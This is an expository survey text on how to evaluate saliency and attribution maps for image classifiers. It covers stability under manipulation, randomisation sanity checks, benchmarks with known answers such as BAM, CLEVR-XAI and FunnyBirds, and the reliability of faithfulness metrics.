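### Whether the model or the explanation is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues don't blame the explanation methods. A gradient correctly measures the effect of tiny changes to one image, before and after the attack. In the earlier example of $t + 0.001\sin(5000t)$, the slopes of 6 and −4 at almost identical inputs are both correct.

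Dombrowski and colleagues are more concerned with a doctor who relies on the heatmap for a clinical decision. The doctor wants to know which part of the scan supports the diagnosis, and an invisible change to the scan shouldn't alter the answer unless the model has started to use different evidence. To check whether it has in a particular case, one can remove the originally highlighted region from both versions of the scan and run the model on each. If the output falls by the same amount, that region matters equally in both, and a heatmap that has moved elsewhere misleads the doctor. If the output falls by different amounts, the model itself is unstable.

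Mehrpanah and colleagues provide evidence that much of the instability in gradient maps comes from the network. They trained the same convolutional network with ordinary ReLU units and with smoothed ones, and measured how much fine detail the gradient maps contained. The smoothed units lowered this measure from 0.390 to 0.202 with the same explanation method. Applying SmoothGrad to the ReLU network lowered it only to 0.286, and did so by moving the map away from the network's true gradient. On the smoothed network, SmoothGrad made almost no difference.

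A stability score can't distinguish these causes, because it is calculated only from the explanations. In February 2026, Sengupta and colleagues proposed a reliability index, $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the explanation under everyday variations such as slight noise or a new version of the model. Gradient-based and Shapley-based methods often scored poorly. Mutual information between a feature and the model's output, calculated over a whole data set, was among the measures that scored better. It doesn't explain any single image, so noise in one image has little effect on it. A constant map scores well for the same reason. Sengupta and colleagues therefore present the index as a complement to tests of faithfulness.

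### What smoothing gains and costs

Smoothing is the usual defence against unstable maps. Dombrowski and colleagues leave the model as it is but compute the explanation on a copy in which each ReLU unit has a rounded corner:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

A lower $\beta$ makes the corner rounder and tightens Dombrowski and colleagues' bound on how far the gradient can turn. With $\beta$ near 1, the heatmaps of manipulated images looked like the original heatmaps again. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, but it needs 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, though they found this much harder.

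The drawback of smoothing is that the map describes a smoothed version of the model. Ye and Farnia measured both the benefit and the drawback for SmoothGrad. They compared gradient maps of the same test images from two networks of the same design, trained on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, of all the pixels in the top 500 of either map, 6% were in the top 500 of both. Smoothing doubled this overlap to 12%, but it also moved the maps away from the original gradients, and more noise moved them further.

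The two networks may rely on different pixels, so the low overlap isn't necessarily a fault. The right amount of smoothing therefore depends on the purpose. Ye and Farnia suggest that someone debugging a particular mistake needs a map close to the gradient. A researcher looking for signs of anaemia in photographs of the retina would prefer a map that doesn't depend on random variation in one training run.

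Smoothing looks less harmful when explanations are judged against something other than the gradient. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing lowers both infidelity and sensitivity under certain conditions. In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) compute explanations for many noisy copies of the image and average only the scores close to each pixel's median, so that a few extreme values can't distort the result. Their maps were more stable than SmoothGrad's. The method only slightly affected deletion and insertion results on the original image, and improved them on noisy copies.

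### Replacing what the model has learned

A method that ignored the model could pass every stability test. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed two tests to catch such methods. They had noticed that an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model, produces pictures much like some published saliency maps. Its output can look convincing because edges often follow the outline of the object.

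The first test randomises the model's weights:

1. Compute the heatmap with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random values, and compute the heatmap for the same image again.
3. Work down through the network, keeping the upper layers random, until no learned weights remain.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

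A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

The second test randomises the training labels:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training images, so that they have nothing to do with the contents.
2. Train a new network on them until it has memorised at least 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images it can only guess.
3. Compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

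Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when all the model's weights were random. When the model was trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps did change, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit and could have been mistaken for sensible explanations.

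Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible in its maps after several blocks of the network were randomised, and the pixel rankings stayed similar when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores. With the signs included, the rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps look similar because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel values. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that this step carries the structure of the image into the map whatever the weights are. Some of this similarity is correct, because with a black baseline, a black pixel contributes nothing to either the trained or the random network, and both maps should give it a score of zero.

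Failing these tests counts against a method because a trained network and a random one behave differently. If the method produces the same heatmap for both, the heatmap can't show what the trained network has learned. For example, a scanner mark has sharp edges, so a heatmap that traces edges would highlight it even for a random network. That highlight would therefore not be evidence that the hospital's classifier relies on the mark.

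### Objections to the randomisation tests

This argument assumes that the trained and random networks respond to different parts of the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this may be false for a single digit on a black background. A random network has nothing else in the image to respond to, so its correct map may also highlight the digit.

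Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the trained and random networks should differ. In one, each image combines two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depends only on the photograph from a particular group of classes, in this case the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network, but for the trained network it highlighted only the espresso, as the plain gradient did. They conclude that both methods pass, and that even a carefully designed test may be too weak to separate them.

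Their evidence consists of example maps, and it doesn't overturn the original result. Guided backpropagation still gives almost the same map for a trained and a random network on ordinary photographs. But the new tasks show that its maps depend at least partly on the model, so the original tests made the method look worse than it is.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, object to two other parts of the procedure. One is the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues used several, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. For patches $A$ and $B$, one of its factors is

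$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If the variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01, two patches with a correlation of 0.5 get a value of 0.50, while two patches of unrelated noise get 0.005. Low similarity counts as success here, so a method that returned pure noise would do extremely well. Gradient maps of deep networks are themselves noisy, which gives them an advantage. The treatment of signs matters too. Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who showed that Integrated Gradients passes if the test keeps the signs.

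The other objection is that randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers with their learned weights until late in the test. If those layers ignore a pixel, the output can't depend on it, whatever the weights above, so a faithful map should give that pixel no credit before or after the upper layers are randomised. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Suppose a unit receives two groups with the same number of signals, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, with random weights, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the strong one.

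Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its 1,000 class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals. The heatmap from layer-wise relevance propagation also barely changed, which was correct because the model's output had barely changed.

These objections would explain a conflict that Binder and colleagues found between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly when the weights were randomised, but beat gradients and Integrated Gradients in a removal test that replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. Several of the researchers had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome. Song and colleagues showed that two other removal tests, ROAR and ROAD, favour smooth maps.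 If the blurring test does too, the two rankings would disagree even if neither measured faithfulness well. Binder and colleagues advise using randomisation only to check whether the heatmap changes, not to rank methods by how much it changes. This advice doesn't depend on which ranking is right.

### Revised tests and current use

Hedström and colleagues proposed two revisions in 2024. The first averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The second randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it needs no similarity measure or layer order. A method that always returned noise would fail this second test because its maps would be just as complex before randomisation as after it.

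A yes-or-no test needs a threshold, which Adebayo and colleagues didn't set. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, randomise one layer at a time and treat a map as changed if its SSIM with the original is below 0.99. They take this value from a study of how people judge the quality of photographs. For a whole data set, they average $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$ over all layers and images and require a result of at least 0.01. This standard is lenient, because in a ten-layer network a method could pass even if its maps stayed the same when nine of the layers were randomised, provided that randomising the tenth lowered the SSIM to 0.9.

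*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests from image classifiers to models that locate objects in a picture. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the original top-down version to a new transformer designed to be interpretable. It measures similarity by rank correlation and ordinary correlation, both without signs. It finds low similarity and takes this as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the learned weights.

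### What passing and failing show

A method that fails the weight test is unsuitable for debugging if the trained and random networks should have different maps. Failing a stability test is less conclusive, because the model itself may be unstable. It is still a good reason not to read much into single pixels, and not to trust a heatmap of an image that someone may have tampered with.

Passing either test is only weak evidence that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes two methods, one of them layer-wise relevance propagation, so that they compare the gradients of all the classes and set some pixels in the map to zero. Both methods then pass the randomisation tests, but the paper says only that the changes may also improve the maps.

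A method can pass both kinds of test without being faithful. Suppose a faithful method gives scores between 0 and 1, and a second method replaces every score $s$ with $1 - s$. The second method ranks the most important pixels last. But reversing any two maps in this way leaves the distance and rank correlation between them unchanged, so the second method is just as stable when the image changes slightly and responds just as strongly when the weights become random.

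## Experiments in which the correct explanation is known

To check whether a map's high scores fall in the right place, an experimenter can build images or labels so that only certain pixels can help the model, then see whether a method gives those pixels high scores. Stability and randomisation tests don't check this. However, the experimenter controls only the data, and the explanation is about the model. If the label can be predicted in two ways, the model may use either, so the experimenter is partly guessing which explanation is correct.

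### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their framework, BAM, has 1,000 images for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene. Every object occurs equally often in every scene, so knowing the object doesn't help predict the scene.

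Yang and Kim checked that the models had learned as intended. When the objects were removed, the object model's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene model's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. A faithful map should therefore assign more importance to the pasted object for the object model than for the scene model. For the scene model, it should usually assign less importance to the object than to the scene pixels the object covers.

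A third test works with any model. An optimiser adjusts the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene leaves the class scores almost unchanged. The credit that an explanation gives to that region should then hardly change either, because blacking out the region produces the same picture with or without the dog, and so lowers the score by almost the same amount.

Grad-CAM did well on all three tests. Plain gradients did well on the second and third, but on the first they gave the object similar credit for both models. Most other methods, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, gave the dog much more credit in over 80% of the images in the third test, even though it had no effect on the output.

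Yang and Kim also varied how useful the dog was. When dogs appeared in all the bamboo forests and in no other scene, removing them lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in at least seven of the ten scenes, removing them made almost no difference. The importance Grad-CAM assigned to the dog closely followed this decline in usefulness, while the importance guided backpropagation assigned to it barely changed.

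### When two cues each suffice

The figure of 78% also shows a weakness in this kind of test. A dog was enough for the model to identify a bamboo forest, but the model still recognised most of the forests without one, so nobody knows how much it relied on the dog in any single picture. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, raise this objection to BAM and to a 2020 data set that gave dogs and birds different backgrounds. When they trained a model on this data set, it was highly accurate with the animal alone, the background alone and both together. The experiment therefore couldn't establish that a correct map highlights only the background.

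Zhou and colleagues solve this by making the competing cue uninformative. They take photographs of two similar bird species, assign new labels by coin toss, and alter every image that received one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. The bird no longer contains information about the label, so a model that ignores the watermark will be right about half the time. With 200 test images, such a model's chance of reaching 95% accuracy is about $10^{-44}$. More generally, if each image keeps its original label with probability $r$, a model that doesn't use the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$.

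The correct region also has to include places where a mark could have been but isn't. Suppose one class has a watermark along the top edge and the other along the bottom. A model may recognise the second class by the empty top edge, and a faithful map would then highlight that edge. An experimenter who counted only the bottom edge as correct would reject the map.

With this design, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on five kinds of alteration: blur, brightness, hue, noise and watermarks. For the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, almost all of a map's total score, ignoring signs, should lie in the region that the alteration can affect. None of the five methods tested (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently achieved this. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of the score inside the region when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would average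 40%.

Some of the credit assigned outside the region may still be correct. A network may detect that an area is unusually bright or blurred by comparing it with its surroundings, in which case changing the surroundings would change the output. This is less of a concern for a watermark, which a network can recognise without this comparison.

### Questions about a single object

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated pictures of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. The model receives a picture and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?". The test includes 39,761 questions about only one object. Different questions about the same picture have different correct maps, so a method can't succeed by highlighting whatever stands out.

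Arras and colleagues report two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that lies on the target object. Rank accuracy is the share of the map's $K$ highest-scoring pixels that lie on the target, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the target. The table gives averages for questions that the model answered correctly. The last column covers only targets of more than 1,000 pixels.

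| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues tried several versions of most methods and report whichever did best on this test. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with black. Someone explaining an ordinary model can't choose between versions this way, because they don't know the correct explanation. Samek had also helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which ranked first.

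The results contradict several earlier ones. Grad-CAM did well on BAM and passed the randomisation tests, but came last here. Its coarse grid is probably part of the reason. BAM's objects are a third to a half the size of the scene, whereas many here are small. On large targets, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55.

Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation tests but did fairly well here. It put 72% of its score on objects of any kind and 58% on the target, so its maps did more than trace every edge in the picture. This fits Yona and Greenfeld's finding that the method's maps depend at least partly on the model.

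To justify treating the target as the correct answer, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which the model can answer only from the object itself. The scores hardly changed, and layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.87 instead of 0.85. This supports the assumption that the decisive information is on the target, but the other objects may still have an effect, because the model has to tell the tiny cyan sphere from everything else in the picture. Integrated Gradients put 97% of its score on objects but only 71% on the target, and some of the difference may come from the model comparing the target with other objects. Arras and colleagues also note that the model could use an object's shadow, which their masks leave out.

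### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a data set in which removing part of the picture doesn't produce an image unfamiliar to the model. They rendered 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. In half of the training images, they removed a random number of parts and counted every species that matched the remaining parts as correct. A bird without a beak is therefore an ordinary input for models trained on these images, so the drop in the class score when the beak is removed shows how much the model relied on it.

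Hesse and colleagues score explanations in three ways:

- Completeness (not the axiom of the same name) is whether the map highlights enough parts to account for the answer, without highlighting irrelevant ones.
- Correctness is whether the parts with higher scores are those whose removal lowers the class score more.
- Contrastivity is whether the map moves to the right parts when the user asks about a different species.

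Redundant cues are a problem here too, since several sets of parts may each be enough to identify a species. One component of completeness compares the map with whichever sufficient set it matches best. This avoids rejecting a correct map, but it can also reward a map for showing a set that the model didn't use. Two other components therefore run the model to check whether its answer stays the same when only the highlighted parts are kept and changes when they are removed.

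Hesse and colleagues calculate a rank correlation $\rho$ for each image and convert the average to $(1+\rho)/2$. Their published correctness scores are therefore higher than the underlying correlations, and a score of 0.5 means no correlation. The table converts the scores back to correlations. "Gradient times input" multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
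|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.52 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | – | – | 0.48 |

The methods were much better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME all scored between 0.74 and 0.95 for completeness. The low correlations for ranking may be partly due to the test, because removing one part at a time has little effect when another part can replace it. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this test treats the parts as if the model processed each one separately. BagNet, which does work roughly this way, had the highest overall score. It evaluates small patches and combines the results linearly.

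Which method works best also depends on the network. Grad-CAM ranked the parts best on VGG16, but on ResNet-50 its ranking had almost no relation to the true order. On the transformer, its contrastivity was 0.48, no better than guessing, while Chefer and colleagues' method scored 0.95. Rollout ranked the parts well on the transformer, but it gives the same map whichever species is being explained.

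More recent results leave the ranking problem unsolved. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on the benchmark's ResNet-50. Their own method, which builds a map from recognisable visual concepts, did best, with 0.78 for completeness, 0.64 for correctness and 0.92 for contrastivity. But they gave it the five bird parts as its concepts, and the benchmark scores explanations on those same parts. Even with this advantage, its correctness score corresponds to a correlation of only 0.28. Grad-CAM's contrastivity was 0.68 in this comparison and 0.78 in the original one, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

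### Shapes on busy backgrounds

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for class activation maps, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. The test images show filled or outlined circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes use the same range of backgrounds, so the background can't predict the class, and the models are tested on backgrounds that weren't in the training set. The models reached about 99% accuracy, which Domeniconi and colleagues take as evidence that the models rely on the shapes.

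This is good evidence that the models don't rely on the background, but it doesn't show that they use every pixel of the shape. A network might tell a square from a circle by the square's corners alone. The test compares each map with a mask of the whole shape, so a map that correctly highlighted only the corners would lose points.

Domeniconi and colleagues mainly use the data to judge metrics, by checking which ones give high scores to maps that match the masks. Their own metric, ARCC, combines ROAD with complexity and a measure of whether the map stays the same when the image is masked with it. ARCC agreed best with the masks, but on FunnyBirds it did about as well as ROAD alone.

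### Shortcuts that the user doesn't know about

In the experiments described so far, the person judging the maps knew where to look, but a hospital usually doesn't know which shortcut its model has learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three cues to all training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

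They verified that a model used the cue by adding it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the images switched to the class associated with the cue, they counted the model as relying on the shortcut. They compared these models with normal ones, in which fewer than 10% of images switched for any cue. This test shows that the cue can determine the answer, but not that the model ignores everything else, although the ideal map in their tests gives all the credit to the cue.

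Adebayo and colleagues then made three comparisons for gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation:

1. When the image contains the cue and the model relies on it, does the map highlight the cue? The methods generally did so for tags and stripes, but were less effective for blur.
2. When the image does not contain the cue, does the map from the shortcut model differ from that of a normal model? If the two look alike, the user has no warning. None of the methods reliably gave one.
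3. When the image contains the cue but the model ignores it, does the map still highlight it? The methods were prone to such false alarms.

The second result doesn't necessarily mean that the maps were unfaithful. If a scan has no mark, a faithful map can't highlight one, unless the model treats the mark's absence as evidence. Because the user has to look at the right images, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue predicts. But a user who can do that already suspects the cue, and could add it to some images and see whether the predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to verify their models.

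The false alarms are more clearly a fault of the methods, because the maps suggest a dependence that the normal models did not have.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some methods may be effective even when the user doesn't know the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues' negative result may therefore depend on how one measures the difference between explanations, though people using the explanations in their study also failed to detect shortcuts they hadn't been told about.

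### Scores based on the object's outline

On ordinary photographs, researchers often treat an object's outline or bounding box as if it were the correct explanation. In the pointing game, a map succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline. Another common score is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the object and the map's pixels above some threshold, divided by the total area the two cover together.

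These scores assume that the model relies on the whole object and nothing else. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and others that report a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. A faithful map for such a model has to highlight the background, which lowers its score. Intersection over union also penalises a map that shows only the part of the object the model uses. In the pointing game, always pointing at the centre scores well on typical photographs.

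CLEVR-XAI's mass accuracy uses the same formula as some localisation scores. It is better evidence of faithfulness than those scores only because CLEVR-XAI's images and questions were designed so that the target determines the answer.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, show how explanations can locate tumours better without reflecting the model's reasoning better. They trained networks to identify three types of brain tumour from 3,064 MRI slices of 233 patients. One version used ordinary training, and the other was also trained to keep its Grad-CAM maps consistent, so that the map of a flipped scan would match the flipped map of the original. Neither version was given the tumour outlines during training.

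| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27% | 36% | Higher |
| Mass accuracy | 11% | 18% | Higher |
| Insertion area | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion area | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Region removal | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

The maps overlapped more with the tumours, but the three tests of faithfulness disagreed. Insertion improved, deletion got worse, and a test that removes whole regions showed no change. The differences in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between groups of patients, so they don't show that faithfulness changed. The two columns also come from different networks, whose confidence may respond differently to damaged images. The study therefore supports its conclusion that better overlap isn't evidence of better faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the new maps are less faithful.

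Both networks classified over 94% of the pituitary tumour slices correctly, yet the highest-scoring pixel was on the tumour in only 7% and 13% of cases. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model can predict the type of tumour in this data set from other information, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. We therefore can't tell from an overlap score whether the maps are poor or correctly show that the networks hardly use the tumour.

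### From built images to natural ones

Yang and Kim concede that success on BAM doesn't guarantee correct maps for natural photographs, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one. Whether that holds depends on why the method failed. Grad-CAM's poor result on small rendered objects is a reason to distrust it for small lesions, but it is weaker evidence against using it on photographs in which one animal fills the frame. Assigning importance to a dog that doesn't affect the output is a more general fault, since natural photographs also contain conspicuous objects that a model may ignore.

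Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic backgrounds and textured parts, and their results hardly changed. This is some reassurance that the images' artificial appearance matters little, but the cues in natural images also overlap, have no clear boundaries and often predict one another, so a model has many more ways to reach the same answer. The models also differ from most deployed classifiers, because the FunnyBirds networks learned from images with missing parts and Zhou and colleagues' networks had only one useful cue to learn.

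The rankings of methods are the results least likely to hold in other settings. Grad-CAM was among the best methods on BAM and the worst on CLEVR-XAI, and its rank on FunnyBirds depended on the network. A team can test methods for its own application by planting a cue in copies of its images, training the same kind of network on them, confirming that the network relies on the cue, and checking which methods find it. This keeps the image type and architecture the same, but it still tests a different network from the one in use.

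## Are the metrics themselves reliable?

The ranking of attribution methods changes between known-answer experiments and between metrics applied to the same model. In a small example from *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) trained a network to read handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, then scored three methods with two faithfulness metrics. The plain gradient came first on one metric and last on the other.

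### Validity and reliability

A metric is valid if it measures the property it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. A valid metric must also be reliable, because readings that vary at random can't measure anything.

We can't directly check the validity of a faithfulness metric on ordinary models because we don't have a map that we know to be correct to test it on. Hedström and colleagues call this the "Challenge of Unverifiability", since nobody can verify a score calculated from an explanation that can't itself be verified. Reliability is easier to check, because we can repeat the measurement under conditions that shouldn't matter and see whether the result stays the same. Failing such a check counts against a metric, but passing it doesn't show that the metric is valid.

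### A comparison with psychological tests

Psychologists have the same problem, because nobody can look up a person's true intelligence. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrow their methods. In the analogy, the network is the person being tested and the attribution methods are a set of tests. Each image is a rater who gives all the tests, and the metric is the scoring rule. This leads to three checks:

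- whether different images rank the methods in the same order
- whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image
- whether different metrics give similar scores to the same maps.

Tomsett and colleagues used one convolutional network, which classified 86% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They compared gradients, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation. Their control was a Sobel edge detector, which does not use the model. One metric was the area over the perturbation curve, with up to 100 pixels removed, either highest score first or lowest score first. The other was the correlation between each pixel's score and the drop in output when only that pixel changed. They replaced pixels with either the average colour of the data set or random colours.

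The first check uses Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings of the methods on different images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same on every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The table shows the results over 10,000 test images.

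| Metric | Average colour | Random colours | Average colour, without edge detector | Random colours, without edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Lowest scores first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Even at the best value, 0.48, the rankings differed between images about half as much as they would by chance. Part of that agreement came from the edge detector, which ranked in the same place for most images. The average scores were very precise because there were so many images, but a method's average is little help in deciding which map to trust for the next image. Low alpha doesn't prove that the metrics are wrong, because one method may be better for frogs and another for trucks, in which case the rankings should differ.

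The effect of the replacement colour is harder to justify, because the maps and images were the same. When the test removed the highest-scoring pixels first, gradient times input ranked best if those pixels were replaced with the average colour, but SHAP ranked best if they were replaced with random colours. For individual maps, the rank correlation between these two versions of the test was between 0.57 and 0.77, depending on the method.

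Removing the lowest-scoring pixels first reversed the ranking, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best. Both give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas removes little information. Replacing pixels with the average colour also changes an edge's contrast rather than erasing it, which puts methods that highlight edges at a disadvantage when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first.

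The metrics agreed poorly with each other. The correlation between the one-pixel metric and the highest-first test ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for gradients. The correlation between the highest-first and lowest-first tests ranged from 0.11 to 0.77, but it would be negative if the tests agreed, since a large drop in output is good in the first and bad in the second. A likely reason is that some images are so fragile that almost any damage ruins the prediction, which makes both drops large whatever the map shows. Fragile images could also explain why different methods' scores on the highest-first test rose and fell together, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67 when the edge detector was left out.

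Tomsett and colleagues present these results as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not as an estimate of how unreliable they are in general. They recommend running the same checks on one's own model and data.

### Agreement between metrics of the same criterion

Stassin and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 metrics, nine attribution methods and three sham maps: random noise, an edge detector and a fixed central spot. They used 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and used Kendall's tau to compare how the metrics ranked the methods by average score. Tau is the share of pairs of methods that two metrics rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 0.9 means both metrics rank 95% of pairs in the same order.

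| Pair of metrics | ResNet-50, ImageNet | VGG16, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and Gini index | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Maximum and average sensitivity | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Randomised weights and randomised class | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Faithfulness correlation with random sets of pixels and with pixels in order of score | 0.82 | 0.73 | Not significant |

The agreement in the first two rows is expected, because each pair of metrics applies nearly the same calculation to the same maps. It means that reporting both metrics adds little, but it isn't evidence that either is valid.

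No pair of faithfulness metrics correlated significantly on all three combinations of model and data. The rankings from pixel flipping, which removes single pixels, also depended on the baseline (the values that replace removed pixels), and the correlation between two baselines was sometimes below 0.2. Selectivity, which removes patches in order of their scores, ranked the methods more consistently, with correlations above 0.85 across black, white and two kinds of random pixels.

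No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three sham maps low. With ResNet-50, pixel flipping and selectivity ranked the random map among the better ones, perhaps because scattered black pixels disrupt a convolutional network wherever they fall.

*Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers* (Stassin, Corduant and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise on a vision transformer with the same ImageNet images. Only maximum and average sensitivity still ranked the methods alike. Some of the disagreement may arise because the paper treats a larger area as better for pixel flipping and a smaller one as better for selectivity, although both metrics remove the highest-scoring parts of the image first.

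This time, the random map ranked low on all six faithfulness metrics, but the metrics were much worse at separating real methods. For faithfulness correlation, the clearest difference that Stassin and colleagues report was between two versions of one method, and the better version scored higher on only 54% of images. Across 2,000 images, 54% is too far from half to be chance, so the metric can detect a difference on average, but it is little better than chance on a single image. With the Gini index, by comparison, Chefer and colleagues' method and RISE differed in the same direction on 98% of images.

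### Ignoring noise and noticing damage

Hedström and colleagues developed MetaQuantus, a procedure that tests a metric in two ways. A good metric should ignore a trivial disturbance and react to a serious one. A disturbance is trivial if the model's predicted class stays the same, and serious if it changes. The tester adds noise either to the image or to the model's weights, computes new explanations, and scores them again. Four numbers between 0 and 1 summarise the result:

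1. After a trivial disturbance, the p-value of a statistical test that compares the old and new scores. A high value means no detectable shift.
2. After a trivial disturbance, how often each attribution method keeps its rank.
3. After a serious disturbance, one minus the same p-value.
4. After a serious disturbance, how often the new score is worse than the old one.

The overall score is the average of the four. The table gives results for ImageNet, averaged over noise in the image and noise in the weights.

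| Metric | Rank kept after trivial disturbance | Worse after serious disturbance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Pixel flipping | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Entropy | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
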